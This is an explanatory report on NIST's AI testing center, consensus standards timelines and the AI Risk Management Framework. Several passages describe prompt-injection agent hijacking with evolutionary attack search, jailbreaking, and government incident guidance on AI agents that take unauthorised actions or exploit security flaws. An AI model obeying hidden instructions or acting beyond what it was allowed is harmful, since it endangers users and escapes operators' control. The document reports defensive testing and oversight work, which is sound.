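# NIST's Voluntary-Standards Culture and the Testing of Frontier AI Models

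## What kind of agency is NIST, and how did it come to test AI models?

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a measurement laboratory in the US Department of Commerce. Its scientists keep the national standards for quantities such as mass, length and time, and develop methods that let others measure things reliably. Since 2023 NIST has also housed a small unit that tests the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities and security weaknesses. The unit has changed its name twice, so it is called "the NIST center" here.

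### A laboratory that serves industry

Most of NIST's work has nothing to do with AI. The services listed on NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), the agency's long-standing web page on AI under a new title, include calibration, time signals, laboratory accreditation and reference materials. Calibrating an instrument means comparing it with a better one and reporting the error. A reference material is a sample whose composition NIST has carefully measured. A food laboratory, for example, can buy a jar of NIST peanut butter, test it on its own equipment and check its results against NIST's. NIST also publishes guidance, such as a catalogue of security controls for computer systems, and sends staff to the committees in which industry writes technical standards. Customers use these services voluntarily. A firm that sends in a gauge wants to know if it is off, because the firm bears the loss if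 nobody notices.

NIST began as the National Bureau of Standards, which Congress created from the Office of Standard Weights and Measures in an act of 3 March 1901. Congress gave the agency its present name in August 1988, in amendments with the short title "Technology Competitiveness Act". The purpose clause, in Title 15 (*Commerce and Trade*) of the U.S. Code, refers to the agency's ability "to enhance the competitiveness of American industry" and its traditional function as the lead national laboratory for measurement. The clause lists public safety last among the things that good measurement supports, after commerce, technological progress, product reliability and manufacturing.

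NIST's statutory functions follow from that purpose. They are to help industry develop technology and bring products to market faster, keep custody of the national measurement standards, help with measurement methods, and coordinate federal agencies' use of private-sector standards. NIST may also enter into contracts, including cooperative research arrangements, so it can work with any AI company that agrees.

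People usually describe NIST as a "non-regulatory" agency, which means it cannot license a product, order a recall, fine a company or make a developer hand over a model. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press report, draws a comparison with cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration runs cars with dummies in them into walls, analyses the data, shares it with the public and prescribes national safety standards. NIST can do the testing and analysis, but it cannot prescribe anything to a car maker or an AI developer, and it needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased model.

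### The preference for standards made outside government

NIST's habits also reflect a rule that covers the whole federal government. Section 12(d) of the *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995* requires federal agencies to carry out their policies using technical standards from "voluntary consensus standards bodies", which are mostly private organisations. An agency may depart from this if following it would break another law or would be "otherwise impractical". The head of the agency must then send an explanation to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, which reports such cases to Congress every year. President Clinton signed the act in March 1996. It continued a policy change from the 1980s that, according to the Department of Energy's page *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995*, was moving the executive branch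 from developing its own standards to using other people's.

OMB's instructions to agencies on this subject, Circular A-119, are older than the act, which wrote their policy into law. The current text is OMB (2016), and OMB's *Circulars* still listed that version in 2026. It defines a voluntary consensus standard by the process used to make it. That process must be open to interested parties, and no single interest may dominate the decisions. There must be due process, with notice of meetings and time to review drafts, and a way to appeal. Participants must also reach consensus, which OMB defines as "general agreement, but not necessarily unanimity".

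The definition of a "standard" includes terminology, test methods, sampling procedures and management practices, but not an institution's code of ethics. An agreed procedure for testing whether an AI model can break into computer networks could therefore count as a standard.

The circular's "must" is a little weaker than it sounds, because agencies need not use a consensus standard where doing so is "impractical". That covers cases where using the standard would fail to serve the agency's needs, would be inadequate or inefficient, or would be less useful than using another standard. Where no suitable consensus standard exists, the agency may write its own or ask a standards organisation to develop one. So the circular would not stop the government from writing its own test for AI models, but an agency that uses its own standard in place of a consensus standard must explain why. Agencies'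 explanations reach OMB through NIST, so NIST administers the preference for consensus standards and is also subject to it.

The duty falls on agencies, and a private firm may ignore a consensus standard until a law, regulation or contract makes it binding. OMB also advises agencies that standards for units, terms and test methods, if mainly empirical, ordinarily need less scrutiny than standards that involve less objective factors. NIST's traditional work is mostly empirical, but AI testing is only partly so. A tester can count how many steps of a cyberattack a model completes, but must judge how many steps make the model dangerous.

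### The vocabulary of AI testing

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Models lose that status quickly as more capable ones appear. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but is now far behind the most capable models.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves under stated conditions. In a simple evaluation, the tester gives the model a fixed set of programming problems, runs its code and counts the solutions that work. In slides dated 27 March for its outside advisory committee, NIST (2026) listed automated evaluations of this kind for software engineering, mathematics and general reasoning. It separately listed "national security evaluations", which test for abilities in cyber operations, chemistry and biology that could have both harmless and harmful uses.

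In adversarial testing, also called red-teaming, the tester acts as an attacker and searches for a model's worst behaviour or greatest dangerous ability. The NIST center's work on "agent hijacking" is an example. An AI agent is a model that can act for its user, for instance by reading email and opening files, and an attacker can try to hijack it by hiding instructions in something it will read. To study this, the center built a replica of Google's office software and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. It later automated the attacker's part with an evolutionary search that produces and improves attacks, and it measures how much of this effort it takes to exploit each model. NIST's reason for this approach is that security benchmarks often overestimate how well a model will hold up against an attacker who adapts.

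Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. For example, a chatbot's developer may train it to refuse questions about making a nerve agent, and may add a second program that scans its answers and blocks harmful ones. Getting around a model's safeguards is called jailbreaking. In their agreements with the center, developers waive their terms of service so that its testers can try to jailbreak their models.

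### Three names in three years

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in NIST. NIST was a natural choice because technology companies were used to working with it and it had published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, that January. The institute depended on cooperation from the beginning. ABC News recounts that leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it and to follow the administration's guidelines for tests. No statute created the institute, which probably made it easier for later officials to rename and redirect it.

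The U.S. AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, in June 2025. *NIST Announcements* (Burkhardt, 2025), a set of slides by the agency's acting director, attributed the change to the direction of President Trump. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) called it "more than cosmetic" because the emphasis moved from safety towards standards and innovation.

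NIST's slides from March 2026 support her point, at least about the center's stated aims. They list its focus areas as the spread of AI through the US economy, foreign adoption of American AI, competition with China, the secure deployment of American AI and its protection from adversaries. The word "safety" does not appear in that list. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had also given NIST much new work, naming the agency in more than 25 of over 90 recommended actions.

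The testing changed less than the aims did. In the same slides, NIST still described evaluations for cyber, chemical and biological dangers, and still counted the hijacking experiments, first published in January 2025 under the center's old name, among the center's achievements. It added a program of quick evaluations of Chinese frontier models, with reports on the company DeepSeek.

In autumn 2026 the center received its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the federal government had adopted "super intelligence" as its term for artificial intelligence in general, and that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate. The new name reflected that change and had little to do with the center itself. NIST also retitled its general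 AI page. Readers can take "SI systems" in the center's documents to mean AI systems, including quite ordinary ones.

### What the center is for, and who runs it

According to NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's current mission is to be "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing and joint research on commercial AI systems. The center is also responsible for working with other parts of NIST on guidelines for measuring and improving the security of these systems, and for helping industry develop voluntary standards. Its other duties are to make "voluntary agreements" with private developers and evaluators, and to lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security.

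Two limits in that text affect what the testers can find. They are to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The list is open-ended and might cover the loss of human control over an American model, but doesn't name it. The text mentions hidden malicious behaviour only in adversaries' systems.

The other limit is that an unclassified evaluation cannot draw on secret material, so it cannot check a model's answers against, say, the classified parts of nuclear weapon design. The center has to turn to agencies that hold such material for help with these questions. By March 2026 it was chairing a task force on the national security risks of AI whose members included the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, the Pentagon and the National Security Agency.

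The rest of the mission is about America's position in the world. The center is to assess American and foreign AI systems and the state of international competition, look for back doors in adversaries' products, and represent US interests abroad "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This last task fits a little awkwardly with the testing, because the center must argue against foreign rules it considers excessive, and a serious finding about an American model would be a good argument for such rules.

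The center has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the government hired Collin Burns and fired him within days, according to 24matins' *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s'en va* (2026). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, without a public explanation. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would run the center in the meantime. The Commerce secretary had sworn Raman in only on 30 June, according to a NIST news release (2026). Zhang (2026), in *Senators Grill NIST Director Nominee*, reported that Raman had promised at his Senate hearing in March to carry out the AI Action Plan and to "enable an era of maximum American innovation".

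The arrangement was still in place in early November, when ABC News carried the Associated Press report, and Raman appears to hold both jobs in December 2026. In the same report, two anonymous former officials said the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this could lead to softer findings, in deference to the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. It is hard to judge how much has changed, because the account rests on those two former officials and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

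The center inherits NIST's way of working, whoever directs it. Companies bring NIST their instruments, experts and draft standards because they expect help and because the agency has no power to punish them for what it learns. The center's access to unreleased models is similar in that it depends on the developer's agreement, and an executive order of June 2026 left the submission of new models voluntary. But the center's testers are looking for faults such as a hacking ability that could delay a launch or a jailbreak that would embarrass the company. Some developers will be glad to hear of these faults in private before an attacker finds them. Others may prefer that nobody looks too hard, or that nobody outside the company hears the result. The question is whether an agency that relies on agreement and trust for its access can search thoroughly for faults its partners may not want found,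 and report them.

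## How are consensus standards made, and can they keep pace with AI?

An international standard can take three years or more to write, because competing companies and countries have to agree on the text. The main international committee for AI standards is SC 42. It belongs to JTC 1, the joint information technology committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its voting members are national standards bodies such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). NIST contributes experts and research but has no vote.

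### From proposal to publication

SC 42 has worked under new rules since 5 October 2026. ISO/IEC (2026) called them the first single set of procedures in the two organisations' history, and they replaced a separate supplement for JTC 1. ISO (2026) explained the main changes in a circular to its members. The best guide to how long most votes last is Standard Norge's *Opplæringstrinn II*, training slides from Norway's standards body. The slides describe ISO's earlier rules, so a few of the numbers may have changed.

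Suppose a country wants a standard for testing how easily an attacker can hijack an AI agent. It may first register the idea as a preliminary work item, which ISO and IEC will cancel if its supporters don't turn it into a formal proposal within 24 months. The members then vote on whether to start the project. The ballot lasts 12 weeks but can be shortened to 8.

If they agree, a working group of experts writes a working draft and passes it to the parent committee, in this case SC 42. The committee may circulate the text as a committee draft, a stage that ISO (2020) described as optional in a guide for delegates. Members normally get 8 weeks to respond, though the committee can allow 12 or 16. The next version is the draft international standard. Translators have 8 weeks to translate it, and the national bodies then have 12 weeks to vote. The committee can add a final draft and a further yes-or-no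 vote lasting 8 weeks, but skips this by default. ISO's staff then prepare the standard for publication. An older ISO planning chart allowed about 20 weeks for the final vote and publication together, or 16 weeks without the vote.

The project must reach approval within 36 months. An international standard can have one extension of up to 12 months, and if it misses that date too, ISO and IEC cancel the project automatically. A standard that used all the time available would take more than six years: two years as a preliminary item, about three months in the proposal ballot and four years as a project. By contrast, Standard Norge gives nine months for a proposal submitted with a text good enough to go straight to the national vote.

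The committee, national and final ballots, including translation, take up 36 weeks of the three-year process, or less than a quarter. Most of the rest is spent drafting and working through comments, so shorter ballots alone would not speed it up much.

### What openness and consensus cost

A World Trade Organization committee has set six principles for deciding whether a standard counts as international. They include transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, and they overlap with the conditions US policy sets for a voluntary consensus standard.

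Openness means that people who did not write a draft can read it and object. The translation and national vote, which together take 20 weeks, are largely for their benefit, because each national body has to send the text to its own experts and agree on one answer.

The effort needed to balance interests is harder to quantify. In ISO and IEC, each country's body has one vote, however many engineers its companies send. But someone still has to recruit participants who do not usually attend and teach them the procedure. A large AI company can pay an engineer to attend meetings for three years, but a hospital or charity often cannot.

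Due process takes time because the working group has to go through the comments after every ballot, which probably takes up many of the months between ballots. The rules also allow appeals against decisions of a subcommittee, the technical committee above it and the management board above that. Most projects presumably never face an appeal, but the possibility gives a working group a reason to settle objections early, even if that means another draft.

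The time needed to reach consensus isn't fixed, because nobody can schedule when opponents will drop their objections. If a deadlock lasts until the 36-month limit, the project ends without a standard.

Committees must also keep published standards up to date. From May 2027 each standard will have a "stability date", a year by the end of which its committee must decide whether to confirm, revise, amend or withdraw it. The committee must review the standard first, and should consider whether it has become outdated (JISC/JSA, 2026). SC 42 could presumably choose early dates for standards it expects to date quickly.

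### How NIST writes its own guidelines

NIST develops its guidelines through a simpler process. It may begin with a request for information, which asks the public questions before the staff write anything. NIST says one such request, on the security of AI agents, drew about 400 submissions. The staff then publish a draft, take comments for several weeks and revise it. Anyone can object, but nobody votes, and NIST decides how to respond.

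Developing guidance through public comment can also be slow. One example is NIST AI 800-1, a guideline on the risk that people will misuse powerful AI models to threaten public safety or national security. NIST issued the first draft on 26 July 2024 and took comments until 9 September, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024). More than 70 experts responded. The center, then still called the US AI Safety Institute, released a second draft on 15 January 2025 and took comments until 15 March. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists the additions, including appendices on evaluation methods, cyber misuse, and chemical and biological misuse, as well as advice for developers of open models, which anyone can download and run.

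The center took less than six months to get from a first draft to a much fuller second one, but then the work seems to have stalled. NIST appears not to have published a final version by December 2026, nearly 21 months after the second round of comments closed. An ISO committee in the same position would have a deadline. President Trump took office five days after the second draft came out, and by that June the center had a new name and new aims, so politics is a likelier explanation for the delay than the difficulty of the subject.

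Draft SP 2400-801 is at a much earlier stage. It deals with "uplift", or how much better people do at a task with an AI model's help than without it. NIST released the initial public draft on 24 November 2026 and will take comments until 22 February 2027, according to its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The center took about four months to revise AI 800-1 after the first round of comments. At that speed, it would have a new version of SP 2400-801 around June 2027.

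Ninety days is a fairly generous comment period for NIST. It allowed 45 days for the first draft of AI 800-1 and only 39 for a November 2026 draft on attacks against AI systems, which it announced in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026).

### Zero drafts

NIST is also trying to speed up the standards bodies. In March 2025 it launched a pilot project to write thorough first drafts, called "zero drafts", and offer them to standards bodies as the basis for new standards projects. Dunietz, who leads the pilot, wrote in *AI Standards Zero Drafts* that people had repeatedly told NIST they needed some AI standards as soon as possible and needed a very wide range of people to help write them. Meeting both needs is difficult because larger groups tend to be slower.

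NIST begins by asking which topics matter most and publishing an outline. After hearing from the public, it writes a full draft, revises it in further rounds and submits the result to a standards body as a proposal. People who would never join SC 42 can take part by sending an email. The standards body must then decide whether to take up the proposal, and NIST expects the text to change if it does.

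The pilot covers public documentation for AI models and datasets, and the testing of AI systems. NIST invited comments on outlines of both in 2025. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) reported that NIST had released the full documentation draft, the project's first document, in July 2026 and would take comments until 16 September. The testing draft was still an outline at the end of July.

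NIST took 16 months to produce one full draft, and the formal process had not yet begun. The pilot could save time if a standards body can send the text almost straight to a national vote, since the formal process might then take less than a year. But if the members want to rewrite the text, the 16 months will be added to the usual three years. The pilot's bigger benefit may be that more people get a say.

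The testing draft is also less ambitious than its subject suggests, because it will offer organisations a general framework rather than focus on specific testing methods. Yet a January 2026 NIST report included testing methods and metrics among the areas where people had identified an urgent need for standards.

### Ten doublings in three years

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has a measure of AI progress that can be compared with these timetables. It gives models tasks that skilled people have also done, and records how long the people took. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defined a model's "50% time horizon" as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that this horizon was doubling about every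 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks.

At one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would double ten times in three years, growing by a factor of 1,024. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. If the trend held, models at the end of 2029 would have a horizon of about 27,600 hours, nearly 14 years of full-time work for one person.

The answer depends heavily on the doubling time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* put it at about seven months, which would mean about five doublings in three years, or a factor of about 35. Even so, either number is a good reason to keep particular tasks and pass marks out of a three-year standard. If a committee picked a task in 2026 because the best models failed at it half the time, ordinary models would probably manage it by 2029, and the task would no longer be much use for testing the best ones.

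The calculation does not show that models will become a thousand times more capable, or more dangerous. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argued that no scale for AI capability has equal steps, unlike the Celsius scale, where each degree is the same increase in temperature. Nobody knows whether going from one hour to two takes as much additional ability as going from 100 hours to 200.

The trend also comes mostly from work that a computer can check. METR's latest tests included some tasks that call for judgement, such as designing a new evaluation, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* likewise found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that the speedup might not be general.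 So the factor of 1,000 matters more for a standard on hacking tests than for one on medical advice, for example. The trend also might not last for another ten doublings.

### Do standards for methods last longer?

Defenders of consensus standards can fairly reply that a standard can leave out the parts that change fastest. It can cover how to run a test and what to report, such as the version of the model, the tools it had and the number of attempts. Testers can then use separate documents, which are easier to change, to set the tasks and the score that counts as dangerous.

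Some of NIST's own drafts already take this approach. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* gives guidance on making test results valid, transparent and reproducible. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes how to build tests to suit different uses of AI.

Somebody still has to replace the tasks, and this keeps getting more expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks, to measure how long people take, would require at least 3,200 hours of work and easily cost more than a million dollars. A committee of volunteers is not going to do that every few months, but a government testing center or an AI company might.

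Test methods and vocabulary do become outdated, though. NIST includes a year in the document number of its November 2026 draft on attacks, even though the draft is a glossary and classification, which one would expect to last. The 2026 edition concentrates on attacks against AI agents and has a new index for them. Similarly, a test that only asks a chatbot questions and marks the answers would miss most of what matters about an agent that works alone for a day.

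### Guidance that did not wait for consensus

The center's guidance on incidents is a useful test of the reply, because the government issued it without a consensus process. The center wrote *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and they published it in October 2026. It contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents.

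The agencies wanted to help developers deal with what they call a control incident, in which one or more AI agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take and thereby compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The definition excludes actions an agent takes because an attacker tricked it with hidden instructions, since the agencies count those actions as instructed. They also define a near-miss, in which an incident was a foreseeable or imminent risk but did not happen.

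The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Developers should give an agent only the access it needs, limit its network connections to an approved list where possible, and have a way to stop it quickly. They should assume that agents will frequently find and exploit security flaws. They should also run drills, notify the government of incidents and share information with the public.

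Much of this advice should still be sound in three years. The agencies expect new technical solutions to keep changing the details, and they postponed further work on scoring incident severity. They also linked many of the practices to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, an older voluntary guide, so the new document draws on work NIST had done at a slower pace.

A consensus body could therefore have written something similar, but not in time. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) records that more than 400 people took part in the agency's workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026. The practices came out five months later, before the workshop's report, which NIST announced on 2 November. An international project that began in May 2026 could have taken until 2029. The reply about methods is right that good advice on method can last for years, but that does not help a developer who needs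 the advice now.

The faster route gave outsiders less of a say. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objected that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. That seems a little harsh, since one of the ten practices is to coordinate with affected parties, and the agencies also ask developers to open channels for those parties to report problems. But both are tasks for the developer, and the agencies wrote the document mainly for developers and evaluators. On a balanced committee, companies whose servers a runaway agent might enter could have delayed the text until it addressed their side of an incident. They may still get that chance if NIST offers the practices to a standards body, as it plans to do with its zero drafts.

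## What does the AI Risk Management Framework ask for?

The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is NIST's best-known guidance on AI. NIST released it on 26 January 2023, eight weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT and before the NIST center existed. It covers far more than frontier models, and a hospital, a maker of hiring software or a company like OpenAI could use it.

### How NIST wrote it

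Congress asked for the framework in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the agency issued a request for information, held three workshops, and took comments on a concept paper and two drafts. Its staff also discussed the framework at public forums and in many small meetings. The AI RMF is not a consensus standard in OMB's sense because nobody outside the agency had a vote, although NIST calls the process "consensus-driven".

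From the start, NIST wanted the framework to be voluntary and "pro-innovation", to apply to any AI technology, to make sense to senior executives and to work under any country's laws. It also wanted the framework to list outcomes for organisations to aim at rather than requirements. Given these aims, NIST could hardly have included numerical limits, because an error rate that is acceptable in software that compresses video might be terrible in software that reads X-rays.

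### What makes an AI system trustworthy

Risk, in the framework, combines how likely an event is with how bad its consequences would be. NIST expects organisations to reduce the risks of AI by paying attention to seven characteristics of a trustworthy system:

- It is valid and reliable, so it does the job it is meant for and keeps doing it.
- It is safe, which means that under defined conditions it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment.
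- It is secure and resilient, so it can withstand attacks and other shocks and recover from them.
- It is accountable and transparent, so people can find out what it did and who is responsible.
- It is explainable and interpretable, so people can learn how it produced an answer and what the answer means.
- It protects privacy.
- It is fair, and its makers manage harmful bias.

The framework's characteristics of trustworthy AI can conflict. For example, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate when data are scarce. NIST advises organisations to analyse such trade-offs but does not tell them which side to favour. It also leaves the choice of metrics, and of their "precise threshold values", to human judgement.

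### The four functions

The main part of the framework, called the Core, sorts the work of managing risk into four functions. NIST divides these into 19 categories and 72 subcategories.

| Function | What the organisation does | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, assigns responsibility and trains staff | 6 | 19 |
| Map | Describes the system, its uses and whom it might help or harm | 5 | 18 |
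| Measure | Tests the system and tracks its risks | 4 | 22 |
| Manage | Decides what to do about the risks and watches the system in use | 4 | 13 |

Suppose a hospital wants to buy software that flags possible tumours on X-rays. Under Govern, its executives take responsibility for the decision. Under Map, the staff write down who will use the software, what it is for and what harm a missed tumour would cause. They should then know enough to decide whether the idea is worth pursuing. Under Measure, they test the software in conditions like those of their own wards and check whether it works worse for some groups of patients. Under Manage, they decide whether to go ahead, and arrange a way to switch the software off if it performs badly.

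About half of the 72 subcategories call for the organisation to document something. Others call for it to have a process, assign a role or make a decision. None contains a numerical limit that a system must meet.

Organisations can also pick the subcategories they want, because NIST did not intend the Core as a checklist. A companion called the Playbook, also voluntary, suggests actions for each subcategory. Users can write a "profile", which adapts the framework to a particular setting. They might describe how they manage AI risks now and how they would like to, then plan how to close the gap. NIST writes some profiles itself. In April 2026 it released a concept note for one on critical infrastructure, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* web page.

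### Who decides how much risk is too much?

NIST states that its AI Risk Management Framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", which it defines as an organisation's "readiness to bear the risk in order to achieve its objectives". If a law or an industry's guidelines already set a limit, organisations should follow it. Otherwise they should define a "reasonable" tolerance of their own and use the framework to manage risks against it.

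NIST does set one limit. If a system presents unacceptable risks, for instance because severe harm is already occurring or "catastrophic risks are present", development and deployment should stop until someone can manage those risks sufficiently. This is a surprisingly strong position for a voluntary guide that aims to be pro-innovation. But NIST doesn't define a catastrophic risk or name anyone outside the organisation developing or deploying the system to decide whether one is present.

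NIST also concedes that a risk management framework may be "not yet readily applicable" in some contexts while the problem of how to specify risk tolerances remains unresolved. It gives no examples, but frontier models seem a fair candidate, because their developers disagree about which abilities are dangerous and how much danger to accept.

### Two developers and one subcategory

Under the subcategory MEASURE 2.7, an organisation should have "evaluated and documented" security and resilience. For example, two developers might each build an AI agent to read a user's email and pay bills. Each asks staff who did not build the agent to hide malicious instructions in 1,000 emails and count how often the agent obeys them. The first developer's agent obeys 4 times and the second's obeys 610 times.

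The table follows both developers through the subcategories that matter most here.

| Subcategory | What it calls for | First developer | Second developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP 1.5 | Set and record a risk tolerance | Up to 1% of attacks may succeed | Up to 70% may succeed, as users must approve each payment |
| MEASURE 1.3 | Involve experts who did not build the system, or independent assessors | Uses a separate in-house team | Uses a separate in-house team |
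| MEASURE 2.7 | Evaluate and document security and resilience | Records a success rate of 0.4% | Records a success rate of 61% |
| MANAGE 1.3 | Plan a response to high-priority risks | Mitigates the risk with a new filter | Accepts the risk |
| MANAGE 1.4 | Document the remaining risk to buyers and users | Does so | Does so |
| MANAGE 1.1 | Decide whether to go ahead | Releases the agent | Releases the agent |

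Both developers have done what these subcategories describe. The second has released an agent that most attacks can hijack, but NIST lists accepting a risk as one of four responses, along with mitigating, transferring and avoiding it.

The Playbook doesn't change this much. For MEASURE 2.7, it suggests red-team exercises and security metrics such as "time-to-bypass", according to the copy on myctrl.tools. A developer can follow that suggestion whether it records that attackers needed four days or four minutes to get past its safeguards. For MANAGE 1.1, NIST's *Manage* page in the online Playbook describes formally weighing a system's risks against its benefits as standard practice. A developer whose safeguards lasted four minutes can do that too, and conclude that the benefits are larger.

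The second developer has arguably violated the framework's intent, and perhaps its wording, since a tolerance of 70% hardly looks reasonable. Under MEASURE 2.6, a developer should also demonstrate that its system is safe and that the remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance. That is the closest the Core comes to a pass mark. But the second developer chose its own tolerance, can argue that the agent is safe as long as users check each payment, and does not have to persuade anyone outside the company.

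Suppose a regulator sets a limit of 2% and has an outside laboratory run the same 1,000 attacks on both agents. The first agent passes, but the second fails, and its developer has to fix it before release even if the company has carefully documented the problem.

The limit would also have problems. Two percent may be too strict for an agent that sorts recipes and far too lax for one with access to a bank account. Developers could train their agents to resist the 1,000 known attacks but leave them vulnerable to new ones. The first developer's low rate of successful attacks might also be due to a red team that was unskilled or didn't try hard. The AI RMF shares that last problem, since a developer that tests badly can still document what it found.

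### The Generative AI Profile

In October 2023 President Biden ordered NIST to supplement the framework with a companion on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. NIST published it in July 2024 as *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually known as the Generative AI Profile or NIST AI 600-1. A public working group advised the agency on governance, testing before release, disclosing incidents, and tracing the provenance, or origin, of content.

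The profile covers 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. Several concern a model's output: confident falsehoods, violent or hateful material, sexual abuse images, biased answers, and copies of other people's work. Others are leaks of private data, the large-scale spread of false information, overreliance on AI, environmental costs, and unvetted components from suppliers. The two closest to the NIST center's work are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and help with cyberattacks. The profile also suggests actions, over 200 according to the online guide *NIST*, and groups them under the framework's four functions.

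NIST limited the list to risks that had evidence at the time, and set aside "speculative risks" that might arise in more advanced systems. That rule was defensible in a guide for ordinary businesses, but it suits frontier models badly because there is the least evidence about the newest models. On biological weapons, for example, NIST relied on studies in which language models gave people little more help than a search engine did. Those studies tested models that are now far behind the frontier.

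The list also has no entry for an AI agent that takes harmful actions nobody asked for. By October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA thought this likely enough to write their ten incident practices, which they issued as a separate document. One of the practices is to verify and strengthen containment before letting an agent resume work. NIST had said it might add risks to the profile as evidence accumulated, but its website still has the July 2024 version.

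### The case for leaving out thresholds

The framework's main advantage is probably its breadth. A bank, a hospital and an AI developer can use the same terms for risk, and a buyer can ask a supplier for its MEASURE 2.7 results without explaining what that means. For example, a bank that read the second developer's records would know about the 61%, and might buy from the first developer instead.

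Defenders can also point to how immature AI measurement is. In 2023 NIST noted that experts had not agreed on robust ways to measure AI risks. It warned that metrics can be too simple, can be gamed, and may miss differences between affected groups. Its 2024 profile still described the science of AI measurement and safety as generally immature. A pass mark written for the chatbots of January 2023 would also soon have been out of date.

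It is hard to assess how widely the framework is used, though its supporters often describe it as widely adopted. NIST publishes examples of organisations that use it, and some state laws and procurement rules refer to it. But there appears to be no study that counts its users or tests whether using it makes AI systems safer. Counting users would be difficult because an organisation that follows 5 of the 72 subcategories can call itself a user.

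In 2023 NIST said it would evaluate the framework's effectiveness later, and it does not seem to have published results since. It listed nine benefits that users should expect, including better processes, clearer documentation and a stronger culture of managing risk. The list does not include fewer accidents or attacks. Better processes may well reduce both, but nobody has shown that they do.

### The case against it for frontier models

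The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked NIST to go further for powerful models that people could misuse (IAPS, 2024). It wanted NIST to recommend that developers set thresholds for responding to dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks, weapons and the model's own autonomy. It also wanted several layers of protection that fail for different reasons. If a developer builds its filter and its monitor from the same model, for example, one clever prompt might get past both.

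This was a modest request, because developers would still have set the thresholds and NIST would only have recommended that they do so. NIST's lack of power to impose limits is not a good defence, because a voluntary guide can contain a number, or at least advise developers to commit to one in advance. The second developer would have found it harder to accept a 61% success rate if it had published a limit of 5% before the test.

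Another weakness is that the framework allows self-assessment. NIST recognises that independent review can reduce bias and conflicts of interest, and it describes keeping a model's builders and checkers separate as a best practice. But MEASURE 1.3 lets a developer use its own staff, provided they were not front-line developers of the system, and those staff still work for a company that wants to release its model. *AI Red Teaming* (2024), by MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, proposed a stricter rule for high-risk AI systems that federal agencies buy. Independent parties would red-team these systems before the purchase and continue while the agencies use them.

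The definition of risk tolerance causes a deeper problem, because it assumes that the organisation taking a risk also bears it. This is roughly true of a factory that uses AI to schedule its machines. But if a frontier model helps a criminal break into a hospital's network, most of the loss falls on the hospital and its patients, who had no say in the developer's tolerance. The developer may lose customers or face a lawsuit, but in the worst cases it would probably pay for only a small part of the harm. NIST advises developers to consult affected communities, but only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so the developer's tolerance also determines how much it consults them.

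NIST acknowledged in 2023 that using the AI RMF alone would not provide the right incentives, and that effective risk management needs commitment from an organisation's senior leaders. For most uses of AI, regulators, customers and courts can supply some of those incentives. A frontier developer deciding whether to release a new model may face less of this pressure, because outsiders often know little about the model until it is released.

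### The revision

President Trump's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 told NIST to revise the framework by removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In March 2026 NIST listed the revised version among its future work. The agency's resource center describes the revision as "in progress" in NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, and NIST appears not to have published it by December 2026. NIST plans to update the Playbook after the framework.

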